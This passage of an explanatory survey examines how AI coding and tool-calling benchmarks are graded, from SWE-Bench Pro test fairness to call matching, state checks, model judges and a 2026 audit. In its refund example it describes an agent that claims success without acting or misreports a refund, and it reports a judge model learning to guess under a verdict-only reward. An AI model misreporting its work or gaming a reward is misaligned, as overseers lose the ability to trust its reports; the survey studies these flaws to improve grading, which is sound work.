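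Kim could not tell whether those four tasks were faulty, their tests gave inconsistent results, or a software dependency had changed since the launch. Whatever the cause, a submission identical to the reference solution would have failed. Four tasks are 3.5% of the benchmark, and a random sample of 30 would contain one of them on average, so Datacurve's 1.1% may be somewhat too low. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), a revision published in June, fixed problems caused by changed dependencies and removed inconsistent tests on some tasks, which may have repaired some of the four. Scores and model rankings stayed close to the original's.

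### What a developer can fairly leave unsaid

No task description can list every requirement. A request for a new button, for example, doesn't usually say that the existing buttons must keep working. *TestJack* (2026), a system for auditing coding benchmarks, treats such omissions as harmless when the writer and reader of a description share a background. It tests whether a reader could have inferred an unstated requirement by checking whether the agents that attempted the task met it.

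This method relies on evidence instead of one reviewer's opinion, but it can excuse real failures. An agent may recognize a requirement and skip it because its training rewarded only behaviour that tests checked, or because it was instructed to make minimal changes. Several models may also misread a task in the same way.

The two model judges in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flagged four tasks that nearly every leading system had solved. Each task's tests required a particular choice, such as a fixed list order or an exact error message, that most agents happened to make. A different but equally correct patch would fail.

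A test that fails because a function name is missing may still be fair. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages, traced the source of the first failed requirement in each of 60 stages. The specifications stated 34 of these requirements outright and implied another 12, and the original code implied the other 14. Three-quarters of the names missing from the agents' programs appeared in a specification the agents had received.

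### Stating the hidden names

The simplest remedy for a case like pylint-4551 is to tell the model that the tests will call a function named `get_annotation`. Similarly, people wrote requirements and interface descriptions for SWE-Bench Pro's tasks so that a model wouldn't have to guess such details. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that these requirements often go far beyond what the tests need and describe parts of the gold patch that no test checks. This leaves the model with less of the problem to solve.

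*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) looks for the least information that would make a task fair. Its method compares the developers' code change with their new tests and lists only the new names that the change defines and the tests use. For each name, it gives the file and, for a function, the signature, which lists the inputs. One SWE-Bench Pro task needs a function that finds a suitable language setting for a computer. The method's hint gives the function's name, location and inputs. A fuller hint, 13 times as long, also gives the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise.

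The researchers compared several kinds of hint on 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose tests depend on new names. The table shows how many of these tasks each model solved:

| Added to the issue text | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT 5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 2 | 38 |
| Names only | 15 | 7 | 37 |
| Names, files and signatures | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| The same, plus descriptions of behaviour | 19 | 16 | 39 |

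Hints that gave names, files and signatures together helped all three models. GPT 5.6 Luna solved more than half of the tasks without hints, so a model doesn't always need to be told the names the tests expect. Many of these names follow the project's conventions closely enough for a strong model to guess them, and it may have memorized others. On three other Python benchmarks, the same hints changed the number of tasks each model solved by at most two.

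The descriptions can reveal part of the answer, because a language model wrote them while looking at the reference solution, but how much they reveal is harder to measure. In a separate run, DeepSeek solved 49 of the 68 tasks when it received names, files, signatures and descriptions, compared with 19 in the last row of the table. The information was nominally the same in both runs, although the layout differed, according to the paper. Each condition had only one attempt per task, and the 30-task difference is a reason to distrust both numbers.

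Stating names in the task description also leaves many tests unfair. It would let a correct patch for pylint-4551 pass, but it wouldn't do the same for sympy-18199, whose description omits whole features, or django-16667, whose description omits a value. For sympy-18199, the task's author could add the two missing issues to the description or remove their tests.

### Testing only behaviour

A designer can instead rewrite the tests so they don't depend on the implementation. For pylint-4551, a test could run pyreverse on a small class and inspect the finished diagram, without calling any function by name.

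Whoever writes such a test still has to decide which outputs it should accept. The user who reported the pylint issue wanted "something like" `a : String`, although the type hint in the example code is `str`. Either word might satisfy that user, so a test that accepts only one would still be too strict.

A test that accepts more answers can also accept wrong ones. When Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests for another pylint task, the new version accepted any absolute file path that mentioned pylint. A correct patch passes, but so would one that used `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports. The new tests met all the researchers' conditions because the researchers did not check them against almost-correct patches. SWE-ABS does include this check.

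### Writing tasks for their tests, or removing bad ones

The mismatch arises because developers did not write the issue, its fix and its tests to evaluate models. They settle many details in conversation, and the tests check the change they eventually agreed on. OpenAI now favours new benchmarks that experienced developers write for testing models. An author who writes the description and the tests together can make sure that both cover the same requirements.

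This takes much more work than collecting tasks automatically, which is one reason DeepSWE has 113 tasks while SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public ones. It also doesn't guarantee correct tasks, as the four failing reference solutions show. Designers can rerun the reference solution with little effort whenever the software around a task changes, but this can't reveal a test that accepts only the reference solution. To detect such a test, they need the correct variants from the near-miss procedure.

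Removing unfair tasks is quicker than rewriting them. *Relic* (2026), a study of cooperating agents, excluded 183 scored items on which the grader relied on something the public requirements omitted or left unclear. It removed every affected item, whether or not the system had passed it, and kept the original results on record. Even so, 123 of the 183 were failures, 21 were passes, and the rest had no official verdict. Removing so many failures will usually raise a system's score, so a comparison is fair only if every system is scored on the same remaining items.

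## Grading tool calls by the call, the resulting state or the answer

A test that requires a specific function name rejects patches that do the same job under another name. Designers of tool-call graders also choose between prescribing the steps and checking the outcome. An agent that handles a refund makes calls, changes a database and writes a message to the customer, and a grader can inspect any of the three.

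### Call matching

Call matching compares the agent's calls with stored ones, usually without running anything. Its best-known user is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark whose method works on the structure of each call, as Patil, Mao and colleagues explain in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. For a single call, the steps are:

1. Parse the model's output into a syntax tree, which separates the function name from the arguments. Output that doesn't parse fails.
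2. Compare the function name with the expected one.
3. Check that every required argument is there and that the model has invented none.
4. Compare the type of each argument, such as whole number or text, with the type in the function's description.
5. Look up each value in a list of permitted values for that argument.

The method scales to thousands of functions because no tool has to run. Its weak point is the last step, since someone has to anticipate every acceptable value.

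In one BFCL item, reproduced in the UK AI Security Institute's *BFCL*, the user asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that shows a six 60% of the time. The available function takes a number of trials *n*, a number of successes *k* and a probability *p*, so the obvious call is *n* = 20, *k* = 5 and *p* = 0.6. An agent could also count the rolls that are not sixes, with *n* = 20, *k* = 15 and *p* = 0.4. Both calls return about 0.13%. A matcher that permits only the first call's values would fail the second call, while a grader that ran both and compared the results would pass it. BFCL runs the calls in some of its single-turn tasks, according to the documentation of EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks.

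*MCPAgentBench* (2025) compares tool names and arguments by default, but compares only the names for tools whose arguments have more than one correct value. This avoids false negatives, but it also lets any argument to those tools pass, however wrong. *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) keeps the strict comparison and reports separately how often a model picks the right function, invents an argument name, omits an argument or supplies a wrong value. This doesn't make the verdicts more accurate, but it shows developers which step of the comparison the model failed.

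When a task takes several calls, the grader also needs a rule about order and extra calls. A grader that requires the exact reference sequence fails an agent that looks up a purchase before refunding it if the reference contains only the refund, even though the look-up changes nothing. A looser rule checks only that each reference call appears somewhere in the agent's record, so it misses harmful extra calls.

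### State checks

A state check ignores the route and inspects what the agent left behind:

1. Set up a database with known contents and make two copies.
2. Run the reference calls on one copy. The result is the expected database.
3. Let the agent work on the other copy.
4. Compare the two databases. A quick way is to compute a hash of each, a short code that changes if any of the contents change.
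5. Pass the agent if the two match.

τ²-Bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, grades customer-service agents partly in this way. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written company policy while it changes bookings, orders or phone accounts. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, list five possible checks: the database comparison, assertions about particular facts in the final state, required information in the agent's messages, required calls, and written statements about the conversation such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". Each task uses a subset. In the airline and retail tasks, as *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes them, an agent succeeds only if it passes both the database comparison and the check on required information.

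Comparing whole databases treats every field as equally important, whereas an assertion tests only the facts a designer has chosen, such as whether the customer's phone is connected again. The telecom tasks in τ²-Bench rely entirely on assertions. Their designers generate each task from small faults with known repairs, then automatically check that the assertions hold after all the repairs and that the task stays unsolved until every repair has run. The second check prevents half-finished work from passing, much as near-miss variants would, but it can't show whether the assertions miss damage elsewhere, such as a change to another customer's account.

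Assertions can also limit how often something happens. In one task from a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the agent must add the comment "Please review this note" to a file. The assertion requires exactly one new comment on that file, so a duplicate fails. But it doesn't check the comment's text, so on its own it would accept a comment with different wording.

A state check cannot detect anything that leaves the database unchanged. *SABER* (2025) divides the actions in τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, into those that change the state and those that only gather information. Across three models, each additional deviation in the number of state-changing actions lowered the odds of success by 55% to 92% on the airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on the retail tasks. These deviations were the decisive predictors of failure, partly because the grader checks the final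 database, which an unnecessary look-up cannot alter.

In some tasks, the agent should leave the database unchanged. According to a Hugging Face copy of the τ² airline tasks, the first one tests whether the agent refuses a cancellation that the policy forbids. An agent that crashes on its first step leaves the database in the same state as one that explains the refusal, so the task needs another check to tell them apart.

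The simulated customer can make mistakes too. Barres and colleagues found simulator error rates of 40% in τ-Bench's retail tasks (12% critical) and 16% in their telecom tasks (6% critical). If the simulator asks for the wrong item, an agent that follows the request leaves the database in the wrong state. The grader correctly detects that the databases differ, but the failure is weak evidence about the agent.

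### Answer checks

The simplest answer check searches the agent's messages for a required piece of text. τ²-Bench uses this check when the customer asks for information, such as a total price. It is fast and always gives the same result for the same message, but it ignores context. A search for "20" matches "200", "order 1204" and "I could not refund the 20".

A language model can compare meanings instead. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses one to grade answers to 1,000 tasks that require agents to find and combine tools. The tools run on 36 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside software. Each task has a list of factual claims that a right answer should contain, 4.7 on average. The grading model gives each claim 1 point if the answer contains it, 0.5 if the answer contains part of it and 0 otherwise, and the answer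 passes if the average is at least 0.75. An answer can therefore pass a task with four claims while leaving out one entirely, but on a task with three claims it can miss only part of one.

The MCP-Atlas verdict does not depend on the record of calls, so any route to the right facts earns full credit. Bandi and colleagues chose this method partly because it takes less manual work. Rival benchmarks that use a custom checking program for each task have fewer than 250 tasks, because people have to write the tasks and programs by hand. Bandi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the servers are live, so their data can change after someone has written the claims.

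*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade each run as a success or failure. The model receives the task, a list of key points that a successful run must satisfy, the agent's calls and the tool descriptions. The 95 tasks involve everyday information such as news and share prices, so any fixed answer would soon be out of date.

### One refund under four graders

Suppose a customer writes, "Please refund 20 from order 118." The agent has two tools, one that refunds an amount from an order and one that cancels an order. Four graders judge the result:

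- **Call matching** requires exactly one call, a refund with order 118 and the whole number 20.
- **The state check** compares the entire database, which stores every refund as a separate entry, in cents.
- **The string check** looks for "20" in the agent's final message.
- **The claim check** has a model judge whether the message states that the agent refunded 20 from order 118. Assume that the model reads the message correctly.

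The agent describes its actions truthfully in most of the variants below. In the double refund, it repeats a call after a slow response but reports only one refund. In the run where it takes no action, it claims success.

| What the agent does | Right verdict | Call matching | State check | String check | Claim check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds 20 from order 118 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
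| Refunds 200 instead | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Refunds 20 from order 181 | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Refunds 20 from order 118 twice | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Refunds 20 and also cancels order 119 | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Does nothing but claims success | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Sends the amount as 20.00 | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |

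The string check passes everything. The claim check catches the wrong amount and the wrong order, but only because the agent reports them in its answer. An agent that refunded 200 and reported 20 would pass. Checking the answer is enough when a user asks for a share price, but not when a user asks for a refund, because the answer may misreport what the agent did.

Call matching makes one error, on 20.00, because the matcher requires a whole number and receives a decimal. Adding 20.00 to the permitted values would fix it. The looser rule, which only requires the reference call to appear somewhere in the run, would pass the double refund and the unrequested cancellation. Comparing tool names alone would also pass the wrong amount and the wrong order, since each of those runs is a single refund call.

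The state check grades all seven correctly because of how this database stores refunds. If the database kept amounts as text, "20.00" would differ from "20" and the correct refund would fail. If it recorded only that order 118 had received a refund, the double refund would pass. Because the check compares the whole database, it would also fail an agent that added a harmless note to the order. It would pass an agent that made the refund but told the customer it had been declined, so catching that error would require the agent to pass the claim check as well.

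### The July 2026 audit

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) audits four benchmarks to see how often such errors occur in practice. The researchers ran one agent on each benchmark and kept the full record of every task. Three experts judged from these records whether the agent had succeeded, and the researchers compared the experts' verdicts with the official ones.

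| Benchmark | How it grades | Agent | Tasks | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | database comparison and checks on the conversation | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | model judge, claims in the answer | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | call matching and state checks | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | model judge, key points | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
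| **Total** | | | **496** | **92** | **18.5%** |

These shares combine runs that were wrongly failed with runs that were wrongly passed. Vaghasiya and colleagues separate the two only for τ²-Bench, where the grader failed eight runs that the experts accepted and passed three that they rejected. Correcting all eleven would raise the agent's score by five tasks, or 4.5 percentage points. For the other three benchmarks, the published figures don't show whether scores are too high or too low.

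The BFCL errors that Vaghasiya and colleagues describe come from its state check, which BFCL uses for conversations with several turns, so the BFCL figure isn't an error rate for call matching. In a set of 50 such tasks, the grader failed 25, 20 of them for a state mismatch. Some of these 20 failures were genuine, because the agent had left out a required action, but others came from a difference in punctuation or in a field irrelevant to the request. BFCL compares the state at the end of each turn, so some runs ended in failure before the agent could correct itself. The audit doesn't include a count of the genuine failures.

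Two τ²-Bench cases show how a grader can follow its rules exactly and still reach a verdict that the experts reject. In Task 7, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, so the agent answers $708. All five expected actions and the database match, but the run fails because the agent's answer doesn't contain the string "1628", a total that includes reservations the customer had asked to cancel. Because the stored answer was wrong, a better text search would not have helped, and a model judge given the same stored answer would probably have failed the agent too.

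In Task 10, a customer asks to return two orders. The agent transfers the customer to a human without calling the return tool, and the grader passes the run because the expected final database is identical to the starting one. Vaghasiya and colleagues count this as a false positive and conclude that grading by final state can reward inaction.

Task 10 is the less convincing of the two. The expected database may have no changes because the task's author forgot the returns, or because the shop's policy didn't allow them, as in the airline task about a forbidden cancellation. In the second case, the agent was right to leave the orders alone, though it may still have needed to explain the refusal itself. The audit's account doesn't mention the policy. The audit's experts had to decide whether the agent had achieved "the user objective", a standard that, taken literally, would count every proper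 refusal as a failure.

### How much weight the audit can bear

Each benchmark's error rate was measured with a single agent, and another agent might have exposed different faults in the grader. Only τ²-Bench was run with Kimi-K2.6, which may partly explain its lower error rate. The table therefore can't be used to rank the four grading methods.

The paper is also unclear about which runs the experts judged. It refers to 496 "expert-reviewed" tasks in one passage and to annotators inspecting "each flagged instance" in another. If the annotators inspected only flagged runs and assumed that the grader was right about the rest, 92 is a minimum. If the 496 tasks were selected because they looked suspicious, 18.5% overstates the error rate of the benchmarks as a whole. Such selection is unlikely for LiveMCPBench, where 95 tasks are the entire benchmark, and for τ²-Bench, whose retail set had 115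 tasks when it came out. The 200 BFCL tasks and 89 MCP-Atlas tasks come from much larger sets, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose them.

The review took 89 hours in all, an average of 10.8 minutes per task. If all three experts read every record, each spent under four minutes per task, which is not long for a conversation with many calls and database changes.

The audit also mislabels Task 7 as part of τ²-Bench Retail, though it concerns flight reservations, which belong to the airline set. Either the example comes from outside the 112 audited tasks or the 112 aren't all retail tasks. The individual cases are still informative, since anyone can check the arithmetic in Task 7, but the 9.8% may not describe the retail tasks alone.

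Two of the four researchers work at CoreThink AI, which had presented its own tool-using agent in *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025). The audit also introduces a replacement benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so its publisher had a reason to find faults in the existing benchmarks, as Datacurve did when it audited SWE-Bench Pro. The planned release of the audit's full records would let others check the 92 cases.

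### Running the same agent 23 times

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times without changing the setup. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

The spread of 18.9 points has at least two sources. The agent took different actions from run to run, and the grader also varied. The grading software calls a language model twice for each task. The first call writes a new list of key points from the task description, and the second judges the run against that list. A strict list and a lenient one can lead to different verdicts on identical work, and the second call may also vary on borderline cases. Isolating the grader's share would require grading one saved set of runs repeatedly, which Vaghasiya and colleagues point out but did not do.

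Causes that affect many tasks in the same run, such as a tool server that is down for an hour, may also have contributed. If each task independently had a 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation over 95 tasks would be √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points. The real figure should be lower, because some tasks are so easy or so hard that their result hardly ever changes. The measured value was higher, at 5.4 points, but with only 23 runs the difference between 4.7 and 5.4 could be chance.

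The standard deviation is more useful than the spread for comparing models, since the spread grows with the number of runs. If two equally good agents each have a standard deviation of 5.4 points, the difference between their single-run scores has a standard deviation of 5.4 × √2, or 7.6 points. A gap of up to about 15 points could be noise. Averaging five runs of each agent would reduce that margin to about 7 points.

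These figures describe one implementation of LiveMCPBench. Mo and colleagues designed the benchmark to use DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and to supply it with key points that people have verified. The software in the audit uses GPT-4.1-mini as its default judge, and it uses the human-written notes only if the model fails to produce a list. On runs by leading Claude models, Mo and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini agreed with people about 75% of the time. They report two figures for DeepSeek-V3, 81.05% in the paper's introduction and 78.95% in its results, a difference of two tasks out of 95. The audit's agreement rate of about 69% is lower than all of these, but it comes from a different agent's runs.

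In Mo and colleagues' experiment, most judges agreed with people more often when using a model's key points than when using human ones, although DeepSeek-V3 did best with the human ones. Generating a list once and reusing it for every run would preserve that benefit and remove one source of variation between runs.

In MCP-Atlas, Bandi and colleagues changed only the judge, having three models grade every task for each of 20 agents. The average pass rate was 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge, 63.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.3% with GPT-5.4. Each agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.1 to 4.6 points, which was enough to move Claude Opus 4.7 from second place to fifth. They advise readers to treat small gaps near the top of the ranking as uncertainty in the grading. Their comparison doesn't show how much one judge's scores vary when it grades the same work again. That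 variation averages out much more in a benchmark of 1,000 tasks than in one of 95.

### Corrections to the τ benchmarks

Users of the benchmark knew about faults like the one in Task 7 before the audit. Princeton HAL, which runs a leaderboard for AI agents, reports on its *Benchmark* page for the original τ-Bench airline tasks that 24 of the 50 have known problems in their grading or description. It also offers a version with only the other 26 tasks. The faults in the removed tasks include expected values of the wrong type, wrong passenger details, and answer keys that include flight cancellations the policy forbids. Some tasks were impossible because they asked for actions on dates that had already passed.

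The 48% is the share of tasks that were faulty in an older version of the airline set, while the audit's 9.8% is the share of verdicts that were disputed, so the two figures don't conflict.

Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, fixed wrong expected actions and ambiguous wording in the airline, retail and telecom tasks and tightened the grading criteria. Many of the corrections came from Amazon's τ²-Bench Verified project, and others came from users, including Anthropic. Sierra published them four months before the audit. The audit doesn't identify the τ²-Bench version it tested, so some of its 11 disagreements may concern faults that Sierra had already fixed.

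### Tool-Veritas and ToolRobustBench

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose a replacement, Tool-Veritas, that runs state checks first. After each turn of a conversation, assertions test whether the agent has, for instance, created a file or updated a record. A model judge then assesses only what a database can't show, such as whether the agent confirmed the change clearly. The judge can't overturn a failed state check, so the agent in the refund example that did nothing and claimed success would fail.

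Six models attempted 70 tasks, and the grader agreed with experts on 401 of the 420 results, or 95.5%:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 346 | 19 | 365 |
| Experts reject | 0 | 55 | 55 |

All 19 errors were false negatives. The grader failed 5.2% of the runs the experts accepted and passed none of the 55 they rejected. Even if those 55 were a random sample, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 5%. They are also less informative than a random sample because 29 of them came from one weak model, Llama-3.1-8B.

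The 95.5% can't be compared directly with the 69% to 90% agreement in the audit, because Tool-Veritas has different tasks and most of them were easy for these models. The experts accepted 87% of the results, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with them 87% of the time. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe the result as evidence for the design, not as a controlled comparison.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), a second set of tool-call tasks with its own human check, tests single calls to simulated tools under disturbances such as misleading tool names or missing data. The grader uses no model judge. A run succeeds if the agent picks the right tool, supplies the stored arguments and returns the expected result. For failures of the tool itself, the grader also accepts different names for the same type of failure.

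Human reviewers who could not see the grader's verdicts assessed 140 results. They agreed with the grader about whether the task had succeeded in 89.5% of the 86 results that could be compared. Zheng and colleagues left out unclear judgements, which may be the cases where an exact-match rule is most questionable. The sample also contains many severe disturbances and failed runs by design, so the error rate on ordinary calls could be lower.

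Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 if two graders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Zheng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for ToolRobustBench, and the kappa calculated from the counts for Tool-Veritas is 0.83. The gap between the two graders is small by this measure, although plain agreement differs by six percentage points.

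## Language models as judges of code

Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro used a language model to decide which of the tests' verdicts were wrong. Developers commonly use model judges to audit test suites. They also use them when they cannot run tests, for example because nobody has built the software environment a program needs, or when a requirement is qualitative, such as that error messages be clear.

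### What the judge has to work with

The simplest design gives the judge only the task description and the code. The judge can grade one program at a time or choose the better of two. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods. When judges scored each program separately from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied, even though every pair had one correct program and one wrong one. Direct comparison worked better, but a grader usually has one submission, not a pair known to contain a correct program.

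A second design also gives the judge a reference solution or a rubric. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), the judge assesses written plans for solving contest problems. It receives an expert's explanation of the solution and the rubric that a human annotator used. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) provides the task, the record of the agent's actions, the submission, a reference implementation and the test results. Three models from different companies label each case separately. An adjudicator then reviews the evidence and their reasoning, with instructions not to follow the majority.

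Other judges can run code, but this helps only if they run the code that was submitted. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed 300 short programs with permission to use Python. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, all of which ended in rejection, but in 168 of them it first replaced the submission with its own corrected version and ran only that. Across all 300 reviews, it accepted none of the 157 buggy programs and rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct.

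### How often judges are right

*CodeJudgeBench* contains 5,352 pairs of responses to contest problems, one correct and one wrong in each pair. The best of 26 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the correct response 82.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that did not reason at length before answering scored below 60%. The judges were mid-2025 models. Accuracy on pairs doesn't measure whether a judge is too strict or too lenient.

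In three newer studies, models judge one program at a time. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), Mahmud used 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Farrag tested six current models on short Python and Java functions. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), Deng, Li and colleagues built USACO-Judge from 900 programs written for the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad.

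| Judge and material | Correct programs accepted (TPR) | Wrong programs rejected (TNR) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, circuits (Mahmud) | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, circuits | 86.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, circuits | 71.1% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4.1, circuits | 41.2% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, circuits | 58.8% | 73.7% |
| Six models, verdict only, short functions (Farrag) | 89.4% | 99.0% |
| Six models, verdict with explanation and fix | 84.0% | 99.2% |
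| GPT-5.5, harder contest problems (Deng and colleagues) | 80.5% | about 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, harder contest problems | 67.6% | about 90% |

The last two rejection rates follow from the published accuracy figures. Most of these judges catch nearly all the wrong programs, and they differ mainly in how many correct programs they reject. Across Mahmud's 12 models, judges rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times. They misapplied rules of the language, invented requirements about timing or style, and objected to legal constructs. Mahmud's prompt warned them not to assume that valid syntax meant correct behaviour, which may have made them stricter.

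Testing judges on small, deliberately inserted errors overstates how well they catch real bugs. On 42 circuit designs, 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs, most of them written by language models, but only 9 of 504 inserted errors.

Judges also become stricter when asked for more than a verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) compared a prompt that asks only for yes or no with one that also asks the judge to explain and fix any fault. By Farrag's calculation, the paper's five older models rejected an average of 41.9% of correct programs with the first prompt and 60.7% with the second. For Farrag's newer models, the figures were 10.6% and 16.0%.

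### When the judge is right and the label is wrong

Even those lower figures overstate the judges' errors. Farrag found that the MBPP tests released with Jin and Chen's study defined their checks but never ran them. All 533 reference programs passed, and so did 252 buggy ones. Farrag relabelled the programs using the strongest tests available, then looked for inputs that made the programs still labelled correct violate their written requirements.

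At least one judge had rejected 135 of these programs under the longer prompt, and 77 of those turned out to be defective. One of the defective programs was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. With corrected labels, judges rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when asked to explain and fix.

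Farrag treats these as secondary estimates because the search concentrated on programs that judges had rejected. It would have missed most defects in accepted programs, so the corrected rates are somewhat too low. Some of the defects are also debatable because they appear only at the largest or smallest numbers a program can handle. If programs with these defects count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

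The initial test of code completions in *Delulu* (2026) has a similar weakness, because a language model had written the labels and nobody had yet run the code. The best judge accepted the right completion and rejected the wrong one in 56% to 90% of cases, but some of its apparent mistakes may be faults in the labels.

### Order, style and irrelevant changes

A program's comments may change a language model judge's verdict, but they don't change a test suite's. Jiang and colleagues found that swapping the order of two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%. In Mahmud's comparisons, Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice on 20 of 114 pairs after a swap, while Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct module in both orders on 98% of the pairs.

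A judge's prompt can affect its verdict even when the code stays the same. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, added cues to the prompt, such as an appeal to authority or a distraction. A distraction lowered one GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. They also cite an experiment in which redundant code misled judges without changing the program's behaviour.

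Removing comments had a smaller effect, lowering average accuracy in *CodeJudgeBench* from 70.3% to 69.3%, which the paper calls a significant decline. Accuracy also varied with which model had written the code, so the judges may be reacting to style as well as correctness.

The order of the judge's own output matters more for some models. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict before the reason. In 15 responses, the judge gave a verdict and then argued for the opposite one. Gemma 4, for example, called a module correct and then explained that it computed the wrong logical operation. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points for three weaker models. Telling these models to trace the logic step by step did not improve their accuracy when the verdict still came first. Making both changes raised it by 11 to 16 points.

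Taking several answers from one judge helped much less. Mahmud drew five answers per module from each of three models, and the majority vote was never more accurate than a single answer. All five verdicts agreed on 93% to 94% of modules, so most errors were ones the model repeated every time. LiveMCPBench scores varied far more between reruns, but in those reruns the agent's actions changed as well as the grading.

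### A judge that must break the program

Deng and colleagues ask their judge, Arbiter, for evidence along with its verdict. Arbiter receives a contest problem and one submission. It can write and run its own tests, but it cannot use the official tests or a reference solution. It then returns a verdict, a diagnosis of any fault, and a short program that generates an input on which the submission should fail. A separate system checks that the input is legal, runs the submission and a reference solution on it, and compares the results.

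Arbiter exposed a bug in one program that had full marks on the official tests. The task was to construct an array that satisfies limits on its minimum and maximum values. The program used 0 to mean "no minimum recorded", but 0 is also a legal minimum. When Arbiter's test required a one-element array whose minimum is 0, the program reported that none exists, although the array containing just 0 is valid.

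A legal input on which a program fails proves the program wrong, and anyone can check it without trusting the judge that found it. But if the judge finds no such input, that doesn't prove the program correct, just as passing any finite set of tests doesn't. Suppose 10% of the programs that pass a test suite are wrong, and a judge can find a failing input for half of those. If it finds none for a particular program, the chance that the program is wrong falls only from 10% to about 5%.

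A strong judge can find many subtle faults that a test suite has missed. Deng and colleagues tested judges on 1,046 submissions that had passed a contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. Arbiter broke 50.7% of the submissions, and GPT-5.5 broke 77.0% without running any code.

The asymmetry also shaped Arbiter's training. In an early trial, the reward depended only on the verdict, and 85% of the training programs were wrong. The model learned to guess, and its tool use fell from 4.9 calls per program to less than one, while its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. In the final scheme, correctly calling a program wrong earned only 0.05 points out of 1, and supplying an input that made the program fail earned another 0.75. Correctly accepting a program earned the full point, because no input can prove a program correct.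 The model could therefore still gain by guessing that a program was correct.

Arbiter is built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model. Training raised the share of wrong programs it broke from 40.6% to 62.7% across all benchmarks, and its verdict accuracy on USACO-Judge from 71.4% to 87.4%. On the harder problems, it still accepted only 67.3% of correct programs.

A judge can find an input that makes a program fail without correctly explaining the fault. Three competitive programmers read 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses and judged 83% correct. Among the reviews that reported such an input for a program that compiled, the input did make the program fail for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the others.

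### What makes training work

While Deng and colleagues changed the reward, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, removed parts of the usual training method to find out which ones a code judge needs. Their judges never run code. Each receives two to five programs for a contest problem and must pick the only one that passes all the tests.

The full method trains the judge with reinforcement learning. The judge writes long reasoning before it answers, and it learns from both right and wrong answers, produced by its current version rather than taken from a fixed collection. The table gives average accuracy on four test sets for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Random guessing would give about 32%.

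| Training method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Fixed collection of answers | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| Right answers only | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |
| No long reasoning | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |

Fresh answers matter most for the smallest model, which without them did worse than guessing, while long reasoning matters most for the largest. The last row also had a smaller output limit, 4,096 tokens instead of 16,384. The largest model scored 62.7% with long reasoning under the smaller limit, so most of its 26-point advantage came from being able to reason for longer. Sampling more answers after training did not make up for any missing ingredient.

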